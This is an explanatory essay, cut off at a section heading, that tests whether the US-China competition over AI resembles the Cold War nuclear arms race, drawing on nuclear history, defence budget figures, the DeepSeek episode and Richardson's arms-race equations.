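# Does the AI race between states resemble the nuclear arms race after 1945?

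## What was the nuclear arms race, and what does the comparison with AI claim?

The nuclear arms race was the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union to build more, and more powerful, nuclear weapons. It began after the Second World War and lasted, with pauses, until the end of the Cold War. Politicians, company heads and scholars now often compare it with the rivalry between states over artificial intelligence (AI), above all between the United States and China. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) mentions electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and some fifty other comparisons for AI, and thinks that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over them all.

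People who compare the AI race to the nuclear arms race often predict that a few states will hoard military AI and use it to dominate the others, splitting the world into advanced countries that have it and emerging countries that do not. Judging that prediction takes some knowledge of what happened with the bomb.

### From one nuclear power to five

The phrase "arms race" is older than nuclear weapons. James Lewis, of the Washington think tank CEPA, says it became prominent in the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European competitors built warships against one another, and appeared again during the rearmament of the 1930s. In an arms race, strictly defined, two or more rivals quickly build up military strength in response to one another.

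The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. It had developed them through the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme under the US Army, which it started because it feared Germany would build a bomb. For the next four years no other state had the weapon. In 1946 the American government proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and continued to develop its own bomb in secret.

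The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Soviet engineers had copied the Nagasaki design closely, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. The CIA had expected the test later, most likely in mid-1953. President Truman responded in January 1950 by announcing work on the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off the fusion of light nuclei. Such a bomb has no natural upper limit on its power. The first full-scale American device, tested in November 1952, released about as much energy as ten million tons of TNT, roughly 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a weapon that drew part of its power from fusion in August 1953, and a modern two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

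Meanwhile, other states built nuclear weapons. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, France in February 1960 and China in October 1964. The spread of a weapon or capability to states or groups that did not have it is usually called proliferation.

By then the superpowers could also reach each other with missiles in about half an hour. In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island. After thirteen days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to remove American missiles from Turkey. The crisis helped bring about a hotline between the two capitals and a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, both in 1963. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came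 into force in 1970. It recognised five states as nuclear powers and barred every other member from acquiring nuclear weapons.

None of this ended the race. The American stockpile peaked at a little over 31,000 warheads in 1967, and the Soviet one kept growing until the mid-1980s. Later treaties capped and then shrank both arsenals. But the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the NPT's review conference that year ended without an agreed document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

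### Three competitions under one name

A nuclear warhead is only a weapon, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, has uses across the whole economy. People who speak of "the AI race" may therefore mean any of three competitions, and they often switch between them within a paragraph.

One competition is over military AI, meaning AI that armed forces use in areas such as target recognition, drones, planning, intelligence and cyber operations. Armed forces and their suppliers compete for an advantage in war. At first glance, this competition looks the most like an arms race.

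Another is over frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Companies build them using very large amounts of compute (computing power, mostly from specialised chips, for training and running AI models). Governments care who leads because the same model can write software, help a biologist and look for weaknesses in a rival's networks. It is unclear how much military strength a lead in frontier models gives a country, and much of the argument about the nuclear comparison depends on the answer.

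The last is ordinary commerce. Firms compete for customers as hard with firms from their own country as with foreign ones. Klyman and Piliero (2024) report in *AI and the A-bomb* that companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments produced two. Hydrogen bombs were not developed this way. Lewis bases his whole case on this competition. He writes that AI "is not a weapon" but a software tool that dozens of private actors develop for profit, and that the best measures of success are revenue and market share.

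That is a fair description of the market for chatbots but a poor one of an AI system that picks out targets for a drone, and Lewis himself lists "deployed military systems using some form of AI" among the things one might count. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found broad agreement among scholars that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, but that it could contain one in military applications.

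People treat the three as one partly out of carelessness, but also because AI lacks the hard lines between peaceful and military activity that exist in nuclear work. Klyman and Piliero point out that a nuclear power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium from spent fuel, so inspectors know what to look for. In AI, a model that helps chemists find drugs may also help someone make a nerve agent, and a firm that wins the commercial competition has the chips and staff that an army would want. But there are still several steps between a good product and a stronger state, and Lewis is right that writers on the subject tend to skip them.

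### Who makes the comparison, and what they mean by it

The most famous sentence in this debate comes from a talk that President Vladimir Putin gave to pupils in Yaroslavl on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year. The organisers expected more than a million children to watch the broadcast. His opening remarks, in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), focus on competition between countries, though he added that he meant competitors, not enemies. He then said of AI: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." This is the translation by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, as quoted by Meyer (2017) in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. The Associated Press (2017) version differs by a few words but has the same meaning.

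People usually quote that sentence alone, which makes it sound like a threat. Putin went on to warn that it would be "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position". He also promised that if Russia came to lead, it would share its know-how with the whole world, "the same way we share our nuclear technologies today". Russia shares nuclear power technology, not weapons. Its state company Rosatom builds reactors in countries including Turkey, India and Bangladesh, and sells fuel for them. So Putin was comparing AI with nuclear power exports, which give the buyer electricity but leave it dependent on the seller. The Associated Press also reported his prediction that drones would decide future wars, so he did expect AI to matter in war as well.

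Nine years later, at an AI conference in November 2026, Putin spoke about dependence on foreign technology rather than about who would rule the world. He warned that Russia must not end up in a position where outsiders "press a button, and everything stops working", or where they quietly turn a program to their own ends, as Kommersant reported in *Путин* (2026). He recalled the foreign partners who had "simply left" and put Russian enterprises in difficulty, and he called for more support for Russian models. He also said that AI might become a still more powerful instrument for creating and for doing harm, including in the military sphere, as RT reported in *Путин* (2026).

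The most literal use of the nuclear precedent comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to report on the security side of economic relations with China. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, but added that these systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is a much higher standard. They proposed giving the government the power to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also proposed that the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top grade in a system that obliges suppliers to fill the government's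 most urgent defence orders before all others. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters the reasoning was that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power, and that China was racing towards AGI (Martina and Tong, 2024). Helberg was then also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the American military. Gibbons reports that Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the present AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

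The Manhattan Project is an odd symbol for an arms race, though, because it was an effort to build the bomb before Germany, which turned out to be nowhere near having one. The arms race with the Soviet Union came afterwards. The commissioners were asking for a similar effort to be first. Their target was also a frontier model in private hands, with the military involved mainly through the priority rating. Even a unanimous call to race is better evidence of how the commissioners see China than of what China is doing.

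The comparison takes a different form in an emerging country such as India. In October 2024 its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told an economic conference in New Delhi that "AI will be as dangerous for the world as nuclear bombs once were". NDTV, in *AI Can Be As Dangerous For World As Nuclear Weapons*, also reported that he named AI beside demographics and connectivity as forces that would change the global order. He was comparing the danger and upheaval that the two technologies bring. A year later he was more concerned with who makes the tools. In a speech that the Embassy of India, Kathmandu, published as *EAM's remarks at Trust & Safety India Festival 2025* (2025), he called for "indigenous tools and frameworks" and said India had a special responsibility because many countries of the Global South look to it for inspiration. India is hard to place in a division between advanced owners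 and emerging non-owners, because it is an emerging economy that has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT.

Chinese state media accept half of the comparison. In July 2026 the editorial *'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?* in the Global Times (2026) took up a distinction from a New York Times commentary, which said that Americans treat cutting-edge AI like a nuclear weapon, to be guarded jealously, while the Chinese treat it more like nuclear energy, to be shared and sold under safety rules. The newspaper objected most to the American assumption that security comes only from monopoly. It also argued that a monopoly would fail because anyone can copy and retrain AI models fairly cheaply, so the technology spreads far faster than nuclear technology did. A state-run paper has every reason to present Chinese companies' commercial choices as generosity, but its point about copying doesn't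 depend on their motives and can be checked.

Others compare the dangers of AI with those of nuclear technology and say little about rivalry. Klyman and Piliero cite three of them. Elon Musk said AI poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a regulator like the one for American nuclear plants. Someone could agree with all three and still think that states are not racing, or that no state could keep AI to itself.

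### Four claims and how to test them

The prediction of hoarding, domination and a split world contains four claims:

1. **Racing:** States are racing over AI as the superpowers raced over the bomb.
2. **Hoarding:** A few states can keep the technology to themselves.
3. **Domination:** Those few can use it to dominate the rest.
4. **Division:** The world splits into countries that have it and countries that do not.

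These claims depend on each other less than they seem to. The United States and the Soviet Union raced for decades although neither kept the bomb to itself, so states can race even when they can't hoard the technology. Domination is harder without hoarding, but perhaps still possible if a lead of a few months were large enough to use. The world could also divide into countries with and without AI even if nobody hoarded it, since some countries may lack the electricity, money or engineers. Whether each claim is true may also differ for military AI, frontier models and commerce.

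To show that states are racing, we need evidence that they are responding to each other. Racing is more likely if a government speeds up its military AI work soon after a rival's step, gives that step as its reason, and would probably not have acted otherwise. Growth with another cause, such as a war already under way or companies seeking customers, is evidence against racing. Speeches should count for little because, as Lewis observes, people usually declare an arms race to press for money or to attack whoever is in office.

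He also raises the harder problem of establishing who is ahead. People could count battleships, missiles and bombs, but AI has many possible measures, including research spending, business adoption and the number of systems in service, and "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". States could still be racing, because governments that cannot measure a rival's strength may well assume the worst and build more. The underlying problem is called the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind.

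The test for hoarding is catch-up time, the time between the leader reaching a capability and a rival matching it. The Soviet Union took a little over four years to match the first American bomb and about three to match the two-stage hydrogen bomb, and the number of nuclear powers reached five nineteen years after the New Mexico test. So China catching up with an American model would not by itself set AI apart from the bomb, though the speed of the catch-up and the number of others that can do the same might. Long or lengthening gaps would support the claim, as would a lasting chokepoint, meaning an essential input that few suppliers control. Klyman and Piliero liken advanced chips to enriched uranium and plutonium in this respect. Short gaps would count against the claim, as would capable open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. But having AI is a matter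 of degree, because a country may hold a copy of a very good model and still lack the compute to run it for an army or a whole economy.

Domination is the claim most people care about and probably the hardest to test. Its strongest version supposes a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to let one state impose its will on all others. Evidence for a more modest version would be a weaker state giving way on something it values because of the other side's AI. Cases where weaker states refuse without suffering for it, or find an inexpensive countermeasure, would count against it. It is hard to show that AI was the cause, because the states with the best AI also have large economies and armed forces, and they often got their way before they had it. Studies of the American nuclear monopoly face the same problem, since in 1945 the United States also had by far the biggest economy in the world.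 Putin's worry about the button adds a form of pressure that has little to do with battlefields, a supplier's power to cut off a customer. This is closer to a reactor owner's dependence on imported fuel than to anything a bomb can do.

Finally, a division between countries requires a lasting line. The NPT drew one by date, recognising as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967. AI has had no comparable event to show which countries are in and which are out. If the claim were right, the same few countries would stay on top year after year, and the rest would use AI on terms that those few set and could withdraw. The claim would look wrong if countries' AI capabilities differed by degree, and if middling countries could improve theirs by building their own models or adapting open ones. The claim's wording also needs testing, because "advanced" and "emerging"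 do not mean the same as "with" and "without". China was a poor country when it tested its first bomb in 1964, while West Germany and Japan were rich and had none.

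## Are states racing over AI in the way the superpowers raced over the bomb?

Political scientists define an arms race more strictly than politicians do. In 1958 Samuel Huntington defined it as a competitive build-up of armaments in peacetime by two states or coalitions with conflicting aims or mutual fears. Michael Wallace added numerical thresholds in 1979. Under his definition, two or more countries raise their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than for domestic reasons. The countries are also roughly comparable in strength, and their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other. Wallace considered growth in military spending of 4 to 5% a year, after inflation, to be normal. In an arms race, the growth is above 10%, and sometimes as high as 20 or 25%.

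Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, applied Wallace's definition to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He notes that other scholars use different thresholds or none, but commonly look for unusually fast growth in spending or forces.

### The nuclear build-up

The United States and the Soviet Union are easy to identify as the rivals, and their arsenals grew at a startling rate.

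| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | about 300 | about 5 |
| 1955 | 2,400 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1967 | 31,300 (peak) | 8,300 |
| 1975 | 27,500 | 19,100 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,200 (peak) |

The American numbers come from declassified US government counts. The Soviet numbers are estimates that Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen compiled for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Older estimates put the Soviet peak at about 45,000. The American stockpile grew by an average of about 50% a year during the 1950s, and the Soviet stockpile grew by about 13% a year from 1960 to 1986.

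The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the prices of the time. In 1998 a Brookings Institution team under Stephen Schwartz estimated that the United States had spent about $5.5 trillion in 1996 prices on nuclear weapons since 1940, or 29% of its military spending over the period. Making the warheads took only a small part of this, and more than half went on the bombers, missiles and submarines that carried them.

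It is harder to show that each side was responding to the other. Truman's decision to build the hydrogen bomb was clearly a response to the first Soviet test, five months earlier. But the American stockpile grew from about 7,300 warheads in 1958 to 18,600 in 1960, when the Soviet Union had fewer than 2,000. Many of the new warheads were small ones for the battlefield and air defence, and the army, navy and air force were competing for them. After 1967 the American total fell while the Soviet total kept rising for nineteen years. "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build," said Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary. So even in the standard example of an arms race, each side responded to the other only some of the time, and it would be unfair to expect states competing over AI to match each other's every move.

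### Scharre's case against an AI arms race

Scharre accepts that the United States and China are the kind of rivals who could have an arms race, but he thinks spending on military AI is too low to call it one. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the American defence budget for 2020, roughly 0.7% of the total. Including private investment would make the figure much larger but weaken the case for calling it an arms race, because most of that money doesn't go into weapons. He prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, which he still thinks is dangerous.

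The 0.7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wallace's test is about growth, and a small share can grow quickly. The Manhattan Project also took less than 1% of the roughly $300 billion the United States spent on the Second World War, so the bomb would have seemed minor in 1945 if judged by its share of the budget.

Scharre still held this view in October 2025, when he told Luisa Rodriguez in a podcast interview that the competition was "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense. He put AI at about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. Judging by its purchases, he said, the Pentagon's top priority was the F-35 fighter, whatever its leaders said about AI. He now describes the competition as one to adopt AI. He expects both countries to have roughly the same AI, and he thinks a lead of some months between their laboratories hardly matters when the American military is five to ten years behind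 the frontier in using it. He draws this lesson from tanks and aircraft, where working out how to use them mattered more than having them first.

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 fits this picture. It gave a separate total for autonomy for the first time, $13.4 billion, or about 1.4% of the request. Most of that was for vehicles. DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* lists $9.4 billion for unmanned and remotely operated aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater craft and $210 million for ground vehicles. The total includes drones that a soldier steers by hand. The trade publication MeriTalk found only $200 million specifically for AI and automation technology.

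Private investment is far larger than these sums. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at about $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. Those figures cover investors' money going into AI companies, but leave out what the big technology firms spend on their own data centres and much of the Chinese state's support. James Lewis of CEPA gives a much smaller American lead, with US private investment almost three times China's. Either way, companies are paying for most of the competition, mostly to win customers.

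### Does the 2027 budget change the result?

In April 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked for far more. Its *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. That is about 7% of a total request of $1.45 trillion.

| American figure | What it counts | Share of the total |
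|---|---|---|
| $5 billion, 2020 | AI-related research and development | 0.7% |
| $13.4 billion, 2026 request | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 1.4% |
| $48.9 billion, 2027 request | AI data centres and other AI projects | 3.4% |
| $53.6 billion, 2027 request | Drones, defences against drones, logistics, training | 3.7% |

Nearly all of the $48.9 billion is for computing infrastructure, from regional centres to containers that forces can take into the field. Ownership would be split between the government and contractors. Much of the drone money has little to do with AI, including $14.4 billion for defences against drones and $13.5 billion for things like leased depots and shipping containers. The software and controls that let machines work together get $4.5 billion. The department describes the drone plan as a multi-year investment, so comparing all of it with one year's budget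 exaggerates its share.

Even so, this is the kind of growth Wallace had in mind. The budget of one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would have risen from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. The whole defence request was 42% above the 2026 budget.

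But it was only a request. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) explained that the regular budget held just $1 billion of the group's money. The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a party with a narrow Senate majority pass a budget bill without the opposition. In October, Myers's *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (2026) reported that start-up money for a new autonomous warfare command depended on the same doubtful bill. Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reported that by late November Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, was saying that Congress had run out of time for the bill and that total defence spending would probably end up closer to $1 trillion.

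That would be about 4% above the $962 billion the Pentagon requested for 2026, which is ordinary growth, as it was in the years before. The Department of Defense's *Program Acquisition Costs by Weapon System* shows the total rising from $609 billion in 2017 to the 2026 figure, about 5% a year before inflation and considerably less after it.

The Senate's bill is somewhat larger. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* puts it at nearly $1.1 trillion, with $6.2 billion listed for drones and defences against them. The F-35 gets $14 billion, so Scharre's remark about priorities still holds. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls this the largest regular defence budget in American history, adjusted for inflation, but also puts it at 3.22% of national income, well below the Cold War average.

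Scharre's conclusion therefore still holds for American defence spending as a whole, assuming Congress passes something like the Senate bill. It looks shakier for drones. The $6.2 billion includes an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, which is a small part of what the Pentagon wanted but thirteen times what the group had in 2026. Arms races have often concerned one kind of weapon, and Scharre counts the competition between Britain and Germany over warships before 1914 as a classic case. If drones are the right category to measure, the growth in spending is abnormal.

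Abnormal growth is an arms race only if a rival is the reason for it. When DefenseScoop asked Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, one of the officials presenting the budget, why drones were needed, he pointed to Ukraine and its ability to fight "drone-on-drone" at low cost and on a large scale. The department also cites lessons from recent conflicts in its budget document. China is a lesser consideration, since an earlier programme that the group absorbed was meant to supply thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. But most of the new money seems to be a response to what drones have done in war, and the United States would probably want them even if China had none.

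The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, does talk about a race. In January 2026 he announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", according to the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes him as saying that military AI "is going to be a race" in which "speed wins". These statements are evidence of how he wants the Pentagon to behave. If budgets come to reflect them, Scharre's argument will need revising.

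### China's half of the race

The best figures for China's military spending on AI are old. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment. About 1.9% of the public contracts that the PLA awarded between April and November 2020 involved AI or autonomy. The South China Morning Post gave the upper end of the estimate as $2.7 billion and compared it with earlier estimates for the Pentagon of $0.8 to $1.3 billion for AI and $1.7 to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. The two forces were apparently spending similar and fairly small amounts, though the Chinese figure excludes secret contracts.

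More is known about China's military spending as a whole. The official budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan, about $277 billion, according to UNN's *China declared a defense budget of $277 billion for 2026*. The Star's *The AI race* (2026) gives the 2025 budget as 1.78 trillion yuan, so the increase is 7%. The Pentagon believes the true figure could be 40 to 90% higher. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* puts spending at $86 billion in 2006 and $335 billion in 2025, adjusted for inflation, which is growth of a little over 7% a year. That growth rate is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold for a race.

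China's official military budget grew fastest before many people had heard of an AI race, which suggests that AI did not set off the build-up. The budget grew by 12.7% a year on average between 2001 and 2014, and by 7% a year between 2015 and 2025, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

The better evidence for a race is what the PLA is doing. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes AI as a key part of Beijing's effort to build a force that can outmatch its rivals in future conflicts. Bresnick and McFaul, with Emelia Probasco, later reviewed thousands of the PLA's procurement documents and found many projects with short deadlines. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, they called this "fast-paced and relatively inexpensive experimentation" and judged that the Pentagon's purchasing system could not keep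 up. If they are right, low spending doesn't prove low effort, and Scharre's spending test would miss a competition that both sides pursued cheaply.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) go further in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, saying that arms race dynamics are already observable, mainly in smaller wars where armies try out AI on the battlefield and others learn from the results. They say China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange such knowledge. Whitney said that in Ukraine, drones and the defences against them now change within weeks. Huntington would not have counted this as an arms race, because it is happening in wartime. It also looks unlike the Cold War, when two governments built up stockpiles that neither used against the other.

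### Is China racing for the same thing?

The superpowers both wanted more and better nuclear weapons. It is less clear that Washington and Beijing want the same thing from AI.

American officials describe AI as a race to be won. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put the country "in a race to achieve global dominance", and a congressional commission called for a new Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. China's national plan of 2017 set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and it included military uses. But the "AI Plus" programme that China's cabinet published in August 2025 is mostly about adoption. Its targets are for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, in an economy where factories, hospitals and government offices all use AI. A country could meet those targets without building a machine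 that surpasses people.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human. They warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears. The procurement research supports their conclusion about China, finding that the PLA is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and is relying on gradual improvements. The PLA may well want to beat the American military, but it apparently does not plan to do so by reaching AGI first.

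Others see China's aims differently. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, said in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI. Lewis believes that China sees surpassing the United States as necessary to restore its former glory, though he thinks the contest is economic. Some Chinese companies certainly want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company is trying to do so. The Chinese government may not need to announce that goal itself if it lets such companies grow and buys from them.

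Public plans are also weak evidence about secret ones. Stalin didn't announce his bomb programme, and the first Soviet test surprised the CIA. What researchers publish can sometimes provide another clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. DeepSeek, by contrast, published the parameters of its best-known model and a paper on how it had trained it. That would be strange behaviour for the centre of a Chinese Manhattan Project, although a secret programme could exist alongside it. On balance, the United States and China both seem to be competing for military advantage in AI, but reaching AGI first is so far more an American government goal than a Chinese one.

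Arbel and Tokson object to the idea of a race for a different reason. The space race ended with the Moon landing, they argue, but AI has no finish line, and a rival can soon copy whatever the leader does. This is a good argument against the view that the first country to reach AGI will have won. But it does little to distinguish AI from the nuclear arms race, which had no finish line either, since the superpowers kept building weapons long after each could destroy the other.

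### The bomber gap, the missile gap and DeepSeek

Americans twice convinced themselves in the 1950s that they were losing the nuclear arms race. At an air show in Moscow in July 1955, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same few new long-range bombers past foreign guests more than once. American intelligence then forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of them by the end of the decade, and in 1956 Congress gave the US Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had asked for. That summer U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields and found far fewer bombers than the forecasts implied. By 1960 the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 long-range bombers, while the United States had more than 500 B-52s alone.

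American fears of a "missile gap" followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Some American forecasters expected the Soviet Union to have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, working from satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four. Kennedy's government still went on with the missile build-up that the false alarm had helped to start, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

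In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as leading American ones, though the company had used a small fraction of the computing power people thought necessary. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compare how the United States and China reacted. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, spoke of a "Sputnik moment" and a "wake-up call". Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua celebrated an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in front.

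Sputnik is a better parallel than the two gaps because it was real, as was DeepSeek's R1 model, which anyone could download and test. In 1957 people wrongly inferred a fleet of missiles from a single satellite, and in 2025 they made a similar mistake by inferring a national lead from a single model. Investors also took R1's cheap training method as a sign that the world would need fewer chips. Nor did R1 prove that China was self-sufficient, because DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia chips. Liu and Widder found that engineers on the Chinese forum Zhihu cheered the model but noted that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

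Liu and Widder argue that talk of an AI race helps create one. Governments use such talk to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, and later point to these as proof that the race is on. The missile gap shows how this can happen. But talk cannot fully explain the race, because the PLA's procurement projects and Ukraine's drones would exist however people described them. Sputnik came from a state missile programme, whereas DeepSeek's R1 was a private company's product. People who treated the two as the same sort of event skipped the question of what R1 did for the Chinese military.

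### What can be counted

Photographs ended the missile gap because missile launchers were large and hard to hide. The superpowers could later sign treaties limiting launchers because each could check the other's from space. But counting launchers did not show how many warheads they could carry. Although the total number of American warheads fell during the 1970s, the number on long-range missiles rose because engineers had learned to fit several on each missile.

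Even a government's own spending on AI is hard to establish. Estimates of what the Pentagon spent on AI around 2020 run from $0.8 billion to $5 billion, depending on who counted and what they included, and Scharre says that the department has no good figure of its own. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, shows why, because no single budget line covers the $13.4 billion for autonomy. Analysts can count drones, chips, data centres and contracts more or less well, but these are mostly inputs to military AI and reveal little about how well it works. Public models are tested publicly, but Rendall and colleagues call assessments of AI's capabilities imprecise and often wrong, and outsiders cannot test the software in a rival's drones.

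Scharre gives the example of two countries that each have a program for controlling a swarm of drones. Neither can tell whose program is better by looking at the drones, and the only sure way to find out is to fight. The belief in a missile gap lasted about four years before satellites showed it was false. A mistaken belief about a rival's algorithms could last much longer, and a government that held it would keep arming against a lead its rival didn't have.

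## Does the same logic push both races forward?

A government that arms because it fears a rival's lead will alarm that rival, whether or not the lead exists. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. He argued that without a world government, states have to protect themselves, and they can end up in a spiral of arming even if none of them is aggressive.

Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether states can tell weapons meant for attack from weapons meant for defence. If attack is easier and the weapons look alike, a state can hardly protect itself without threatening others. Missile submarines made the nuclear dilemma milder. They were hard to find, and their early missiles were too inaccurate to destroy missile silos, so they were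 useful for retaliation but poor for a surprise attack. Accurate land-based missiles with several warheads each had the opposite effect, because one missile could threaten several silos.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so offensive AI is hard to tell from defensive AI. It is less clear whether AI makes attack easier. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear it will help locate submarines and mobile missiles, and others who expect countermeasures to prevent this.

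Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to skimp on safety. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but racing states usually hide what they have.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, put this kind of spiral into two equations in the 1930s:

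dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the armaments of two states, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which they grow. The term ky stands for fear. The state arms faster when its rival has more weapons, and k is how strongly it reacts. The term −ax stands for cost, since a state with a lot of weapons finds it harder to pay for more. The constant g is grievance or ambition, which would make the state arm even if its rival had no weapons. The constants l, b and h are the other state's equivalents of k, a and g.

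Suppose that a = b = 1 and g = h = 1, and that both states react mildly to each other, with k = l = 0.5. The first state's arms level stops changing when 0.5y − x + 1 = 0. Since the states are alike, x = y, and both settle at 2. They build up to that level if they start below it and cut back to it if they start above.

Now let k = l = 1.2. With x = y, the growth rate is 1.2x − x + 1, or 0.2x + 1, which is always positive and rises as arms increase. Two states that start with no arms have about 32 units each after ten units of time and about 268 after twenty.

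The race settles down if the product of the two cost terms, ab, is greater than the product of the two reaction terms, kl. In both examples ab is 1, while kl is 0.25 in the calm case and 1.44 in the runaway one. Because the reaction terms are multiplied, one calm state can be enough to stop the spiral. If k is 1.2 but l is 0.5, then kl is 0.6, and arms settle at 5.5 for the nervous state and 3.75 for the calm one.

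Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They only partly fit the Cold War. Harold Brown complained that the Soviets built whether the Americans built or cut. In Richardson's equations, that would mean that l, the strength of the Soviet reaction to American arms, was close to zero, and that h, the Soviet drive to build regardless of American arms, was large.

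The cost term may differ most between the two races. Missiles earn nothing, so a large arsenal drains its owner's budget. But companies pay for most AI, and a better model can bring in customers and investors who pay for the next one. In Richardson's terms, commerce makes a and b small or even negative, and growth could then keep accelerating even if the two governments hardly reacted to each other. Outside observers would find this hard to distinguish from a race driven by fear. The argument applies less to drones and other military AI, which governments still have to buy.

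### A game between two states

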